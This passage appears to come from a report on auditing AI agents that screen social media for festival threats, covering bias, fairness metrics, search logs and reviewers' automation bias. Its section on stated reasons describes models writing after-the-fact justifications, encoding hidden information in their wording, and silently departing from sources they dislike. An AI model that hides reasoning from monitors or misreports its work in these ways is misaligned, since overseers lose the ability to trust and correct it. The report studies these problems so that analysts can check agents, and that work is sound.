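An overall accuracy test would have hidden this problem. Averaged over all emotions, GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 57% and a recall of 69% on the AAVE tweets, almost the same as its 55% and 70% on the full sample.

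One likely cause is swearing, which influenced the models' labels more than the labels given by people who speak the dialect. Another is that the training data contains few examples of the dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites an estimate that African American Language makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because filters for quality and toxicity remove a disproportionate share of it.

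Dorn and colleagues' results are limited because the tweets date from 2010 to 2014, only three annotators spoke the dialect, and one person alone labelled about a quarter of the AAVE tweets. An angry post also isn't necessarily a threat, but some commercial tools use emotion to assess people. According to the complaint, ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) have bought licences for ONYX, whose maker advertises that it can track shifts in a person's "sentiment and emotion" and identify their level of risk.

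Dialect still affects newer models, though not always for the worse. Haq and Saldías tested Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B with instructions in AAVE, Singaporean English and standard American English. The models almost never refused the dialect prompts. Their answers to those prompts were slightly closer to the reference texts than their answers to the standard English ones, but also more negative, especially about politics and religion. The researchers wrote the dialect prompts with a model's help, and they did not test how models judge dialect speakers' posts. Neither study tested a leading model from late 2026, so the size of the effect in those models is unknown.

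Training can reduce the problem or add to it. Latimer, a version of GPT-4o-mini with further training on more diverse texts, had a false-anger ratio of 2.6, only slightly better than the original's 2.8. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, were about 4% less accurate on African American Language than on mainstream English and often scored the mainstream version of a text higher. A developer who adds more dialect to the training data could therefore lose some of the benefit at the next stage, when a reward model scores the answers.

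### Names, nationality and religion

The evidence on names suggests uneven accuracy more than consistent prejudice. *NameBERT* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 1,041 factual questions whose answers were people's names. GPT-4o answered 33.6% correctly, and its accuracy varied substantially with the origin of the name. English names were the largest group, but GPT-4o was more accurate on names of some other origins. When it was wrong, the names it gave had roughly the same mix of origins as the correct answers, so it wasn't systematically replacing, say, Japanese names with English ones. An agent with this weakness could confuse two people more often in some communities than in others.

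The language of a question can also affect a model's answer. *Assessing Agentic Large Language Models in Multilingual National Bias* (2025) asked models to rate countries for purposes such as applying to university. GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet often rated a country differently when asked in that country's language. In the university task, the effect was substantial for China, Japan, Germany and South Korea, but much smaller for English-speaking countries.

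The evidence on religion is older. Haq and Saldías describe a study in which GPT-4 and other models of its time did well on standard bias tests but showed hidden biases, which were strongest for race and weaker for religion.

None of these studies tested how a model rates threats. The festival team could test this itself by changing only the name, religion or language in harmless posts and comparing the scores.

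### Old labels and earlier alerts

People have to supply the correct answers used to train or test a filter. In Dorn and colleagues' study, the best models' labels for joy, anger and disgust agreed more with those of annotators who didn't speak African American Vernacular English (AAVE) than with those of annotators who did. If the study had treated the non-speakers' labels as correct, the models would have looked more accurate on those emotions.

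The labels used to train threat models often come from earlier investigations, which depend on where investigators looked. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 incidents a year, but police watch one so closely that they record 80 of its incidents and only 20 of the other's. A model trained on those records will rate the first neighbourhood as four times as dangerous. If police respond to its alerts by sending more officers there, the next year's records may be even more lopsided.

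Old records can prolong bias for a long time. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* mentions a CBP social media tool that reportedly keeps personal information for 75 years, so a false alert from 2026 could still be on file in 2101.

### Why every error rate can't be equal

Suppose the agent scores two groups of 100,000 harmless accounts each, and wrongly flags 500 in the first group (0.5%) and 1,500 in the second (1.5%). The overall false positive rate is 1%, so the team won't notice the difference unless it calculates the rate for each group. Raw totals can also mislead. If the first group had a million accounts, it would have 5,000 false alarms to the second group's 1,500, although each account in the second group would still be three times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

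If each group's scores follow a bell curve, a gap this large appears when the second group scores only 0.4 standard deviations higher on average. Raising the threshold until the agent flags one in 10,000 of the first group would reduce false alarms for both groups, but the second group's rate would then be about 4.6 times the first group's instead of three times.

The team may want the system to treat both groups equally, but there are several ways to define that. Rearranging the earlier formula for precision gives

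*f* = *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *P*) / *P* × *r*

where *f* is the false positive rate, *b* the base rate, *P* the precision and *r* the recall. Suppose that 1% of group A and 2% of group B are real threats, which is far more than at any festival but keeps the numbers readable. With a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.8 in both groups,

group A: *f* = 0.01/0.99 × 1 × 0.8 ≈ 0.8%

group B: *f* = 0.02/0.98 × 1 × 0.8 ≈ 1.6%

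The team can equalise any two of the three measures, but the third will then differ:

| Equal in both groups | Differs | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (50%) and recall (80%) | False positive rate | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Recall (80%) and false positive rate (0.8%) | Precision | 50% | 67% |
| Precision (50%) and false positive rate (0.8%) | Recall | 80% | 40% |

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017, during a dispute about COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its developer replied that a high score was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. Both claims can be true when the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ.

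The formula doesn't justify every gap in false positive rates, though. If precision and recall are equal across groups, one group's false positive rate can be three times another's only if its base rate is also roughly three times as high, and the usual evidence for base rates comes from records that uneven policing distorts.

For the festival, the false positive rate is probably the best measure to compare between groups. It shows how often the agent wrongly flags harmless people, who make up nearly everyone it assesses, and the team can measure it without finding any real threats. Ten real threats are far too few for comparing recall.

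### AI screening in US immigration

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses an AI tool to analyse open-source and social media data for possible threats and reasons to refuse entry, according to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) *AI Use Case Inventory*. CBP classes the tool as "high-impact", which means that its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counts 35 law enforcement uses in this class. According to FedScoop, DHS appears to have exempted many other uses that it would normally presume to be high-impact.

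The unions cite spending records for several more tools at DHS and the State Department. One is Babel X, which Brookings also says CBP uses to screen accounts. Another is from Zignal Labs, which claims to analyse more than 8 billion posts a day. These sources show what the agencies bought and what the vendors advertise, but not how officers use the tools.

US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides on green cards and work permits, reported 12,502 social media checks in the 2025 financial year. It now plans to collect account names from about 3.5 million people a year. At the 2025 rate, it would check about one in 277 of them, so checking everyone would require far more staff or automation.

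The government disputes much of the unions' account. According to CBP's inventory entry, an officer reviews the tool's output, which is never the sole basis for a decision. In a memorandum, the US Attorney argues that the unions have combined different agencies' programmes into one, and cites a cable that allows officers to revoke a visa only when they have specific information that makes the holder ineligible, not on suspicion. The US Attorney also denies that the evidence shows the State Department checking the social media of all 55 million visa holders, and points out that the unions identified no one who lost an immigration benefit because of USCIS's checks.

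Human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Discussing an earlier inventory, Just Security says DHS decided that some tools didn't affect people's rights because a person reviewed the output. Just Security objects to this reasoning because people tend to defer to machines and the output may still be used in an investigation.

So far, the government has lost several of the related court cases:

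- In September 2025, a federal court in Massachusetts found that the government had violated the Constitution in its campaign against non-citizens' pro-Palestinian speech. The opinion, *Deportation Ruling* (2025), notes that there was little dispute over the facts. In January 2026, the judge limited the remedy to members of the organisations that had sued, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).
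- A judge in California ruled that revoking visas over speech violated the First and Fifth Amendments but didn't order the government to stop, as NOTUS's *Judge Rules Rubio’s Efforts to Deport Students Violated Their Right* reports.
- On 1 October 2026, a judge in New York allowed the unions' case to proceed, according to EFF (2026), a digital rights group that represents them. That ruling doesn't decide whether the unions' claims are true.

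These cases are about whether the government may punish people for their views, not whether a model misread anyone's posts. The memorandum says that three green-card holders in the complaint were not found through surveillance technology or screening. If that is true, a more accurate model wouldn't have protected them, because the problem was what officials chose to treat as a threat.

Although there is strong evidence of bias in the requirement, bias in the models is plausible but unmeasured. The tools' false positive rates for different languages, religions and nationalities are unknown. New America found that only 16% of the contractor-supplied AI uses in an earlier DHS inventory came with any information about performance. The State Department revoked 8,000 student visas in 2025, but it isn't known how many of those cases, if any, began with an AI alert.

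### Are human analysts any better?

Defenders of automated screening can rightly reply that human analysts are biased too. Dorn and colleagues cite research showing that white Americans often misread African Americans' emotions, for example by mistaking ambiguous expressions for anger. In their own study, annotators who didn't speak AAVE saw more disgust in AAVE tweets than speakers of the dialect did, and swearing influenced them more.

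But the outsiders saw less anger than the dialect's speakers did, so the models weren't simply copying a human habit when they wrongly detected anger. This compares how often each group saw anger, not how often each was wrong, and the annotators weren't intelligence analysts. No study described here gave analysts and an agent the same threats to judge, so we can't tell from this evidence which is more biased.

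People can at least object to a bad requirement. Before the State Department revoked the visa of Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student, a senior official worried that the government might punish her without evidence of antisemitism or support for terrorism. The department went ahead anyway, and an immigration judge later ended the deportation case. The court had a written record of the official's doubts.

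A machine's bias is easier to measure than an analyst's, as long as testers can get access to the machine. They would need about 1,550 harmless posts from each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 0.5% and 1.5% with a standard statistical test. An agent could score all 3,100 posts overnight, while an analyst who spent five minutes on each would need about 258 hours and would probably guess the purpose of the test long before finishing.

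A model's bias can also spread further than an analyst's. If three analysts make independent mistakes and each wrongly flags 1.5% of a group, the chance that all three flag a given harmless person is about 0.0003%. If three agencies use the same model with the same settings, that chance could be as high as 1.5%, and each agency might treat the others' alerts as confirmation. Real analysts fall somewhere in between, because colleagues often share training and prejudices. Updates to a shared model also reach every agency, so a single update could fix an error in all of them or introduce a new one.

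## How analysts can check what was searched, discarded and concluded

The festival agent may report fewer threats because the weekend was quiet or because a model update made it miss more of them. To tell which, the safety team needs a record of what the agent did and some checks that don't rely on that record.

### What a search log must hold

A usable log lets analysts reconstruct what the agent could have reported as well as what it did report:

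| What the log holds | What analysts can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The goal, word for word, and any later change to it | Whether the agent drifted from the request |
| Each query, with the time and the tool | Which names, languages and sites the agent tried |
| Each result the agent saw, including those it didn't open | Whether it passed over a threat in a snippet |
| Each item it dropped, with the score and the threshold | Which posts nearly triggered an alert |
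| A saved copy of each page | Whether the page supports the report |
| Each failed request | Which sites remain unchecked |
| Versions of the model, prompts and filter settings | Whether an update changed the results |

Analysts can't recover missing results by rerunning the query, because the same query can return different results even moments later, as *DR Tulu* showed. The log also has to record what the agent saw, which may differ from the search engine's ranking. In the system described in *Bridge Evidence* (2026), for example, the software never shows the agent the same document twice. An analyst who worked from the ranking alone would be wrong about when the agent read some documents.

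The report's citations can't replace a log, because the page an agent cites may not be the one that influenced its answer. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) kept a GPT-5.4 agent's searches fixed and had the model write its final answers again. When they put a page's facts under headings and in lists instead of plain paragraphs, the model cited the page about 0.5 more times per answer. Even when they changed nothing, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a page came out differently.

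The record should also include analysts' own decisions. The Cipher Brief piece on AI and analysis recommends attaching to each item its source, the system action that surfaced it and the analyst's decisions about it. It also recommends preserving each judgement as first made, so that nobody can soften it in hindsight.

Security features can show that nobody altered a log, but not that the log is complete, as Theodoro (2026) points out in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*. In one of Theodoro's experiments, an agent ran 86% of its 1,283 actions through a tool that bundled many operations into one call, and the logs recorded only the calls. A festival agent's log could likewise show 40 searches as a single entry, without anyone intending to hide them. If the search tool numbers every request itself, a missing number will reveal a lost entry, but it won't reveal searches the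 agent ran without that tool.

If the city deletes most rejected posts soon after the festival, the team has to finish any check that needs the full log before the deletion.

### Why the agent's stated reasons may not be the real ones

The log usually includes some of the model's written reasoning, which might attribute the trader's score of 85 to the question about refuelling the generators. That may be true, but the score could instead have come from the trader's angry tone.

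Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways a model's written reasoning can mislead. The model may reach an answer and then write a justification for it. It may need the written steps to reach its answer, even though the words don't reflect the calculation. It may also encode information in its choice of words, where a reader won't notice it.

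In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models. Google DeepMind described monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" than monitoring past models, though it still found the reasoning legible. Anthropic still finds some unfaithful reasoning in its tests, but less in more powerful models.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models by removing single steps from their written reasoning. For OpenAI's o4-mini, 74–88% of the steps were necessary to reach the answer on five of six tasks. Most general-purpose models usually gave the same answer when a step was removed. A model may not need several steps to decide whether a review is positive, so this result doesn't prove that the written steps misrepresented how the models reached their answers.

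In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), models had to report faithfully what a source said, even if they disagreed with it. In 65.1% of its reasoning about sources it disagreed with, Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o most often departed from the source without saying so. Claude's reasoning looks responsible to a reader who doesn't know that the task was to report the source accurately, which is another reason to log the goal word for word.

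Stated reasons still have some value. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of one answer helps other models predict how that model will answer similar questions. Analysts can therefore treat a stated reason as a lead and test it. In the trader's case, they could have the agent score the file ten times with the refuelling question and ten times without it. If the average barely changes, the question probably didn't produce the 85.

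### Finding the mistake in a failed search

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAuditor*, studied 1,243 failed searches by eight open-weight models. The logs averaged 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. For each log, an annotator marked the earliest decision that led to the failure and gave it one of six causes:

| Cause | Share of failures | What it could look like at the festival |
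|---|---|---|
| Mishandled candidates | 27.2% | The agent fixes on the angriest trader and never compares anyone else |
| Gap in coverage | 22.8% | It never looks for the forum where the threat appeared |
| Neglected requirement | 19.1% | It reports a threat against a different festival |
| Unverified source | 16.5% | It relies on a snippet without opening the post |
| Fact attached to the wrong person or thing | 11.3% | It gives one trader another trader's vehicle pass |
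| Unsupported answer | 3.0% | It names a time of attack that no post mentions |

The researchers then tested whether models could do the annotators' job. Their best system, also called SearchAuditor, has a model read each log three ways: as a whole, backwards from requirements that the answer didn't meet, and forwards through the agent's decisions. It then compares the three diagnoses with the evidence and proposes a repair.

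With GPT-5.5, SearchAuditor identified the exact step where the search went wrong in 44.9% of logs and the right cause in 54.8%. It produced a sound diagnosis and a fully satisfactory repair for 32.3%, compared with 26.6% for the best alternative. Only one person labelled each log, so some of SearchAuditor's apparent mistakes may be reasonable disagreements. But its task was also easier than the festival team's would be, because it was told that every search had failed and the team wouldn't know that.

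### What a log cannot show

The 22.8% for gaps in coverage is surprisingly low, since missing evidence accounted for more than half of the errors in five of Liu and Zhu's six agents. This is possibly because Liang and colleagues kept only failures that annotators could explain from the log. They started with 1,674 wrong answers and discarded 431. In some of the discarded runs, the decisive evidence never entered the log because the search tool or the pages had failed. Others had ambiguous questions, damaged logs or answers that turned out to be acceptable.

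This selection can't explain the whole difference. The 22.8% represents 284 failures. Even if all 431 discarded runs had been gaps in coverage, the share would have been

(284 + 431) / 1,674 ≈ 43%

The definitions probably matter more. Liu and Zhu checked whether a key document ever turned up, while Liang and colleagues labelled the first mistake. An agent that misreads a clue and then searches the wrong country never finds the key document. Liu and Zhu would count this as missing evidence, but Liang and colleagues could label it a neglected requirement.

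Their data suggest that many agents lacked the evidence. The correct answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text in only 25.0% of the failures. It may have appeared in other words in some of the remaining 75%, but probably not in all. Their conclusion that most failures "are not retrieval failures" is therefore more accurate about how the failures began than about what the agents had found.

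At the festival, nobody has marked the relevant posts in advance, and the five threats in the chat group do not appear in the log. A reviewer will therefore mostly find mistakes in how the agent handled the material it found, and could spend weeks improving the agent's reasoning when its main problem is where it looks.

### Checking a report claim by claim

A correct answer doesn't guarantee a sound search. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (June 2026), Wang, Feng and colleagues studied 2,790 logs from successful and failed runs. They divided each log into segments, and experts marked those in which the agent made or relied on a harmful mistake. Such mistakes appeared in 67.7% of all logs and in 36.9% of the logs that ended in a correct answer.

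Experts marked mistakes in 60.5% of the segments in which agents chose between candidates, but in only 2.9% of those in which agents searched. A reviewer with little time should therefore start with those choices. The figure for searching is low partly because a failed search didn't count as a mistake in itself.

One example shows how a mistake spreads. An agent had to identify a snooker match from clues about both players, including the year the loser turned professional. It settled on a match too early and later used the winner's year to satisfy the clue about the loser. That error is easy to spot, but correcting it wouldn't help, because the agent had already chosen the wrong match.

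Wang and colleagues built DRIFT, a system that lists each claim in an agent's log, notes where the agent first relies on it, and grades its support as direct, weak, missing or conflicting. It then traces which later steps depend on poorly supported claims. Across four models, DRIFT raised the F1 score for finding the faulty segments from 22–34% to 48–55%, but it still located the first mistake in only 20–24% of logs.

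An analyst can apply the same method to a single alert. In the trader's case, the organisers' list might directly support the claim about the lost pitch, while the only evidence for the vehicle pass is a photo from last year. Nothing supports the claim that the trader is planning a fire. The analyst should check each claim against the saved pages, not the agent's summaries, because a summary may contain the mistake the analyst is looking for.

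The forum post about stolen gas canisters would pass this check even if nobody had stolen any.

### Sampling what the agent discarded

*Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) shows how little analysts can learn about recall from the items that a system passes on. In its example, AI reviewers pass 200 of 1,000 papers to human experts, who accept 120. The experts' decisions are consistent with recall of 100%, if none of the other 800 papers are acceptable, and with recall of 13% (120 of 920), if all of them are.

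Discard sampling narrows this range. Analysts read a random sample of the rejected items and use it to estimate how many of all the rejected items are relevant. Lawyers call this method an elusion test and use it when software sorts documents for a court case.

Suppose the agent keeps 150 relevant posts and discards 10,000 others. Analysts read 300 of the discards and find nothing relevant. That sounds reassuring, but if 100 relevant posts were among the discards, each would have a 97% chance of escaping the sample, and the chance that all of them would escape is about

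0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.8%

Analysts can therefore be 95% confident from the sample that the agent missed no more than about 100 relevant posts. If it missed 100, it found only 150 of 250, a recall of 60%.

Larger samples give tighter limits. The times below assume one minute per post:

| Discards read, none relevant | Relevant posts that may remain | Lowest likely recall | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 100 | 60% | 5 hours |
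| 1,000 | About 28 | 84% | 17 hours |
| 3,000 | About 8 | 95% | 50 hours |

If the analysts find three relevant posts in the sample of 300 discarded posts, the best estimate is that the agent discarded 100 relevant posts in total, but the 95% range is roughly 20 to 290.

The method works much less well for rare threats. In the original festival count, two real threats were among the 9,892 posts that triggered no alert. A sample of 300 has a 6% chance of including either one. Analysts would have to read about 7,700 posts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They can learn more by checking the sample for a broader category, such as any post that expresses hostility and mentions the site. If the agent has discarded many of those, it has probably discarded threats too.

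*FOMO* (2021) argues that lawyers shouldn't worry too much about missed documents, because these rarely cover a topic that the found documents don't. In its main example, lawyers have found 100,000 relevant documents at 80% recall, and the chance that the missed ones contain a new topic is at most about 2.6%. At 60% recall it is 4.3%. But the calculation assumes that missed documents resemble found ones. An agent that can't understand local slang will miss the threats written in it. And even if every missed threat concerned a familiar topic, such as the north gate, the team would still need to know about each one.

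Checking a sample of an agent's discards also can't reveal anything the agent never retrieved. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) had agents search for papers that could inspire new research. About half of the relevant papers never appeared in the search results during an agent's run. The agents also left out many relevant papers that did appear, and a sample of discards could catch only those.

### Comparing two independent searches

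A second search can show that the first one missed something, and the overlap between them can help to estimate how much. Suppose one search finds 80 relevant posts, another finds 60, and 40 appear in both. The second search found half of the first one's posts. If it also found half of all relevant posts, then its 60 posts imply a total of 120:

estimated total = 80 × 60 / 40 = 120

Together the searches found 100 different posts, so they missed about 20. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) traces the formula to studies of fish in 1896 and waterfowl in 1930, and applies it to people searching for medical papers. It also warns that the estimate is zero when the larger search includes everything the smaller one found, even though both may have missed some items, and infinite when the searches share nothing.

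The formula assumes that finding a post in one search doesn't make the other search any more likely to find it. Two runs of the same model break this assumption. Suppose there are 200 relevant posts, and half of them use only the festival's nickname. Each run finds 80% of the posts with the official name and none of the others. Each run then finds 80 posts, and about 64 appear in both:

estimated total = 80 × 80 / 64 = 100

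The runs have found 96 posts between them, so the team would estimate a recall of 96%. The true figure is 48%.

*Unsatz* (2026) measured a similar dependence between runs when two agents repeated scientific discovery tasks. A further run succeeded in 70% of the cases that the same agent's first run had solved, but in only 6% of those it hadn't.

Yet repeated runs can differ a great deal. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's research agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times. A typical report named 162 organisations, products and other things. Two typical reports shared about 12% of their combined names and just over 1% of their combined web addresses. New names were still appearing in the tenth report. The test used only one prompt, but it shows that another run can be worth doing even though it isn't independent.

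Chang and Zhang explain that if the searches tend to find the same items, the formula gives a minimum for the number missed. In the first example, at least 20 posts would be missing, so recall would be at most 83%. A small overlap is therefore a warning that the searches have missed a lot, but a large overlap doesn't show that they have found nearly everything.

Using a different model helps somewhat, but two models can fail on many of the same questions. Of Liu and Zhu's 830 questions, GLM 5.1 got 109 right that Kimi K2.6 got wrong, and Kimi got 68 right that GLM got wrong. Both failed on about 147, compared with about 66 if their failures had been unrelated. For a more independent check, the festival team could also use a different search engine, or ask a local person to search without seeing the agent's results.

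The searches shouldn't divide up the work, however. If one covers English posts and the other Portuguese posts, they will find few of the same posts, and the formula will greatly overestimate the number missed. Analysts also need to match posts exactly. In one of Theodoro's tests, records were matched by what they described instead of by an exact identifier. A range meant to contain the true total 95% of the time then did so only 40% of the time, and nothing in the output revealed the problem.

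Checking discarded papers can be a better use of experts' time than running another search. In Chang and Zhang's example, three AI reviewers had together selected 120 acceptable papers, 90 of which were selected by only one reviewer each. A fourth reviewer of the same kind would add at most 30 on average. If the reviewers tended to find the same papers, checking 192 randomly chosen discards would find at least 36, and would also measure how many were missing. The fourth reviewer could still take less of the experts' time, because they would need to read only its new suggestions.

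### Planting test posts

The team can also plant fake threats and count how many the agent finds. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

Software between the agent and the search engine can add test posts to the results, which keeps them off the public web, where they could frighten people or set off another agency's system. The software should add a post only when a query would plausibly have found it, so that the test covers the agent's choice of queries as well as its filter. Adding the post to every set of results would test only the filter. The software must also intercept any alert about a test post before it reaches the police.

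If the team plants 20 threats and the agent reports 16, its recall is 80%, but with so few posts the 95% confidence interval is 56–94%. If it reports 80 out of 100, the interval narrows to 71–87%. The team should also plant harmless posts, such as another drummer promising to blow the roof off, because an agent that reported every post would have perfect recall.

The main weakness is that people can plant only the threats they think of. If nobody on the team knows the festival's Portuguese nickname, no test post will use it, and the agent could score 100% while missing every real post that does. The team could reduce this problem by basing some posts on old cases and asking people from different communities to write others. It should also replace the posts regularly, so that nobody adjusts the agent to pass a familiar test.

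### Giving a rival explanation to a separate searcher

Before acting on a serious alert, the team can ask another searcher to investigate a different explanation. The first agent's explanation is that the trader is planning a fire, so the second searcher could look for evidence that the trader has found a new pitch and needs power for a freezer.

The second searcher should start without the first one's log. Liang and colleagues tested this on questions Kimi K2.6 had answered wrongly. Starting again from the original question corrected 9.4% of the answers. Returning to the point of the mistake and telling the agent to reconsider corrected only 5.6%, perhaps because the earlier reasoning still influenced it. A specific repair from SearchAuditor corrected 17.4%, so a good diagnosis can work better than a fresh start. Repairs from two other auditing methods corrected 4.2% and 6.1%.

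Analysts then need to compare how well each explanation fits the evidence. The vehicle pass and the refuelling question fit both, so they don't help analysts choose between them. A confirmed booking for a new pitch would favour the freezer, while a message asking how to disable the fire alarms would favour the planned fire. Counting the facts on each side would be misleading, because an agent that looks for support will usually find some.

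Taking a vote among several agents isn't a good solution either. Chang and Zhang prove that if agents share the same picture of the evidence, no amount of agreement among them can show that they are right. SearchAuditor uses a model to settle disagreements by going back to the log. Replacing that step with a vote lowered its full success rate from 31.7% to 25.3% on a sample of 300 logs.

A rival explanation can still leave out the truth. Someone else may have been using the trader's account.

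### What each check catches and costs

The festival team could test the agent with planted posts before the gates open, then check its claims and rival explanations before anyone acts on an alert. At the end of each shift, the team could review a sample of what the agent discarded, while there is still time to follow up a missed threat.

| Check | Error it catches | Error it cannot catch | Cost |
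|---|---|---|---|
| Read the search log | Dropped leads, failed requests, drift from the goal | Threats on sites the agent never reached | About 45 minutes per log for the experts in the 2,790-log study, or under 4 minutes for SearchAuditor |
| Remove a stated reason and score again | A stated reason that made no difference | A reason that made a difference but shouldn't have | About 20 extra scorings per reason |
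| Compare each claim with the saved page | Invented, exaggerated or misattributed claims | A false page that supports the claim | Minutes per alert, longer if someone has to phone a source |
| Sample the discards | Relevant posts that the filter often rejects | Very rare threats, and anything the agent never retrieved | About 5 hours per 300 posts |
| Run a second search | Posts that only one search finds | Blind spots that both searches share | A second search budget, plus time to match the results |
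| Plant test posts | Known kinds of threat that the agent misses | Kinds of threat that nobody thought to plant | Writing and replacing the posts, and software to contain them |
| Investigate a rival explanation | Evidence that fits a harmless explanation equally well | A true explanation that nobody proposed | One more search per serious alert, plus an analyst's time to compare the results |

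## How well people catch an agent's errors

The checks described so far work only if somebody notices what they reveal. An officer on the festival's night shift may open the search log, see nothing odd and approve a wrong alert. In experiments, people reviewing AI output often make this mistake, and most are confident that they haven't.

### Too much trust and too little

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow bad advice, for example by sending police to the trader because the agent gave a score of 85. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, for example by assuming there were no threats on a night without alerts.

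The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, where people reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. Both mistakes have contributed to deaths. In 2003, the Patriot missile's automated identification system failed in two accidents that killed three people. Defaulting to the automated settings was established practice. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

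The festival officer could make both mistakes in one shift. Because 93% of the alerts are false, the officer will come to expect each new one to be false. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes a related "prevalence effect", in which people looking for something rare answer "no" more often and so miss more of the real cases. The agent is also almost always right when it raises no alert. The officer may therefore dismiss one of the eight real threats the agent reported and not think to look for the two it dropped.

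### Reading a report without having done the search

People who do a search themselves see the dead ends, the pages that wouldn't load and the results that didn't fit. Someone reviewing an agent's search usually gets a finished report that leaves most of this out.

The style of an agent's report can also mislead readers. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) argues that readers take fluency and confidence as signs of trustworthiness. This works fairly well between people, because a confident speaker who turns out to be wrong loses credibility, but a language model can sound just as confident without that risk. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that training on human feedback rewards output that looks correct to people, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones people miss.

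In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people catch such errors. They had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases where they didn't fix it, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

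Checking code differs from checking a threat report, but in both cases the reviewer receives finished work that looks fine and has a flaw they will find only by checking the right detail.

A smaller experiment comes closer to open-source research. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to judge whether a web agent running on GPT-5 had answered research questions correctly. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could read the agent's log and search the web, but they still accepted almost half of the wrong answers. They also had no good way to tell whether the agent had looked everywhere it should, and one said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

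### Soldiers with 50 articles and 30 minutes

AI can still help analysts who are short of time. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave 29 German soldiers 30 minutes to answer questions about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria. The soldiers were studying for a master's degree in intelligence. They all had the same 50 news articles, about a third of which were directly useful. Fourteen had a tool that answered questions, summarised articles and labelled names and places, while the other 15 had keyword search.

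The group with AI scored 18.2 points on average, compared with 11.5 for the group without it. The AI group did much better on questions with short factual answers, such as how many people were injured. On three of the seven sets of questions, mostly those that needed a longer argument, the difference was too small to rule out chance. The AI group's probability estimates were closer to those of experts overall, but its soldiers were no more confident in their sources than those in the other group.

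The experiment shows that AI improved the soldiers' answers. It doesn't show that AI saved them time, because soldiers with and without it all finished in 30 minutes, which was the limit. Nitzl and colleagues suggest that AI can save time by comparing the soldiers who used it with the seven experienced analysts who produced the model answers. Those analysts worked without AI or a time limit and took 3 hours and 49 minutes on average. The experiment also doesn't show whether the soldiers would have noticed mistakes by the tool, because the researchers didn't plant any.

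### Nine thousand people and a silhouette

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people respond to advice in a national security setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide within seven or ten seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

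Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with moderate knowledge and experience, and 16% for those with the most. Moderate knowledge of AI may therefore make people more willing to follow its advice.

These rates don't measure automation bias directly, because they include people who switched to the right answer. Participants had identified only 53% of the aircraft correctly during practice, barely better than guessing, so it often made sense to consider a second opinion.

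Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. This time they counted how often people switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. The predicted rate was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The researchers think military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it. Another likely reason is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77% of answers right in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public.

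### Better than people alone, but not better than the best

The largest summary of such research is *AutoAnalysis*, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), which covers experiments with generative AI. It uses Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples:

| Comparison | Results included | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
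|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 1,955 | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | 171 | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. But the negative figure means that, on average, either the person or the AI alone would have done better than the two together.

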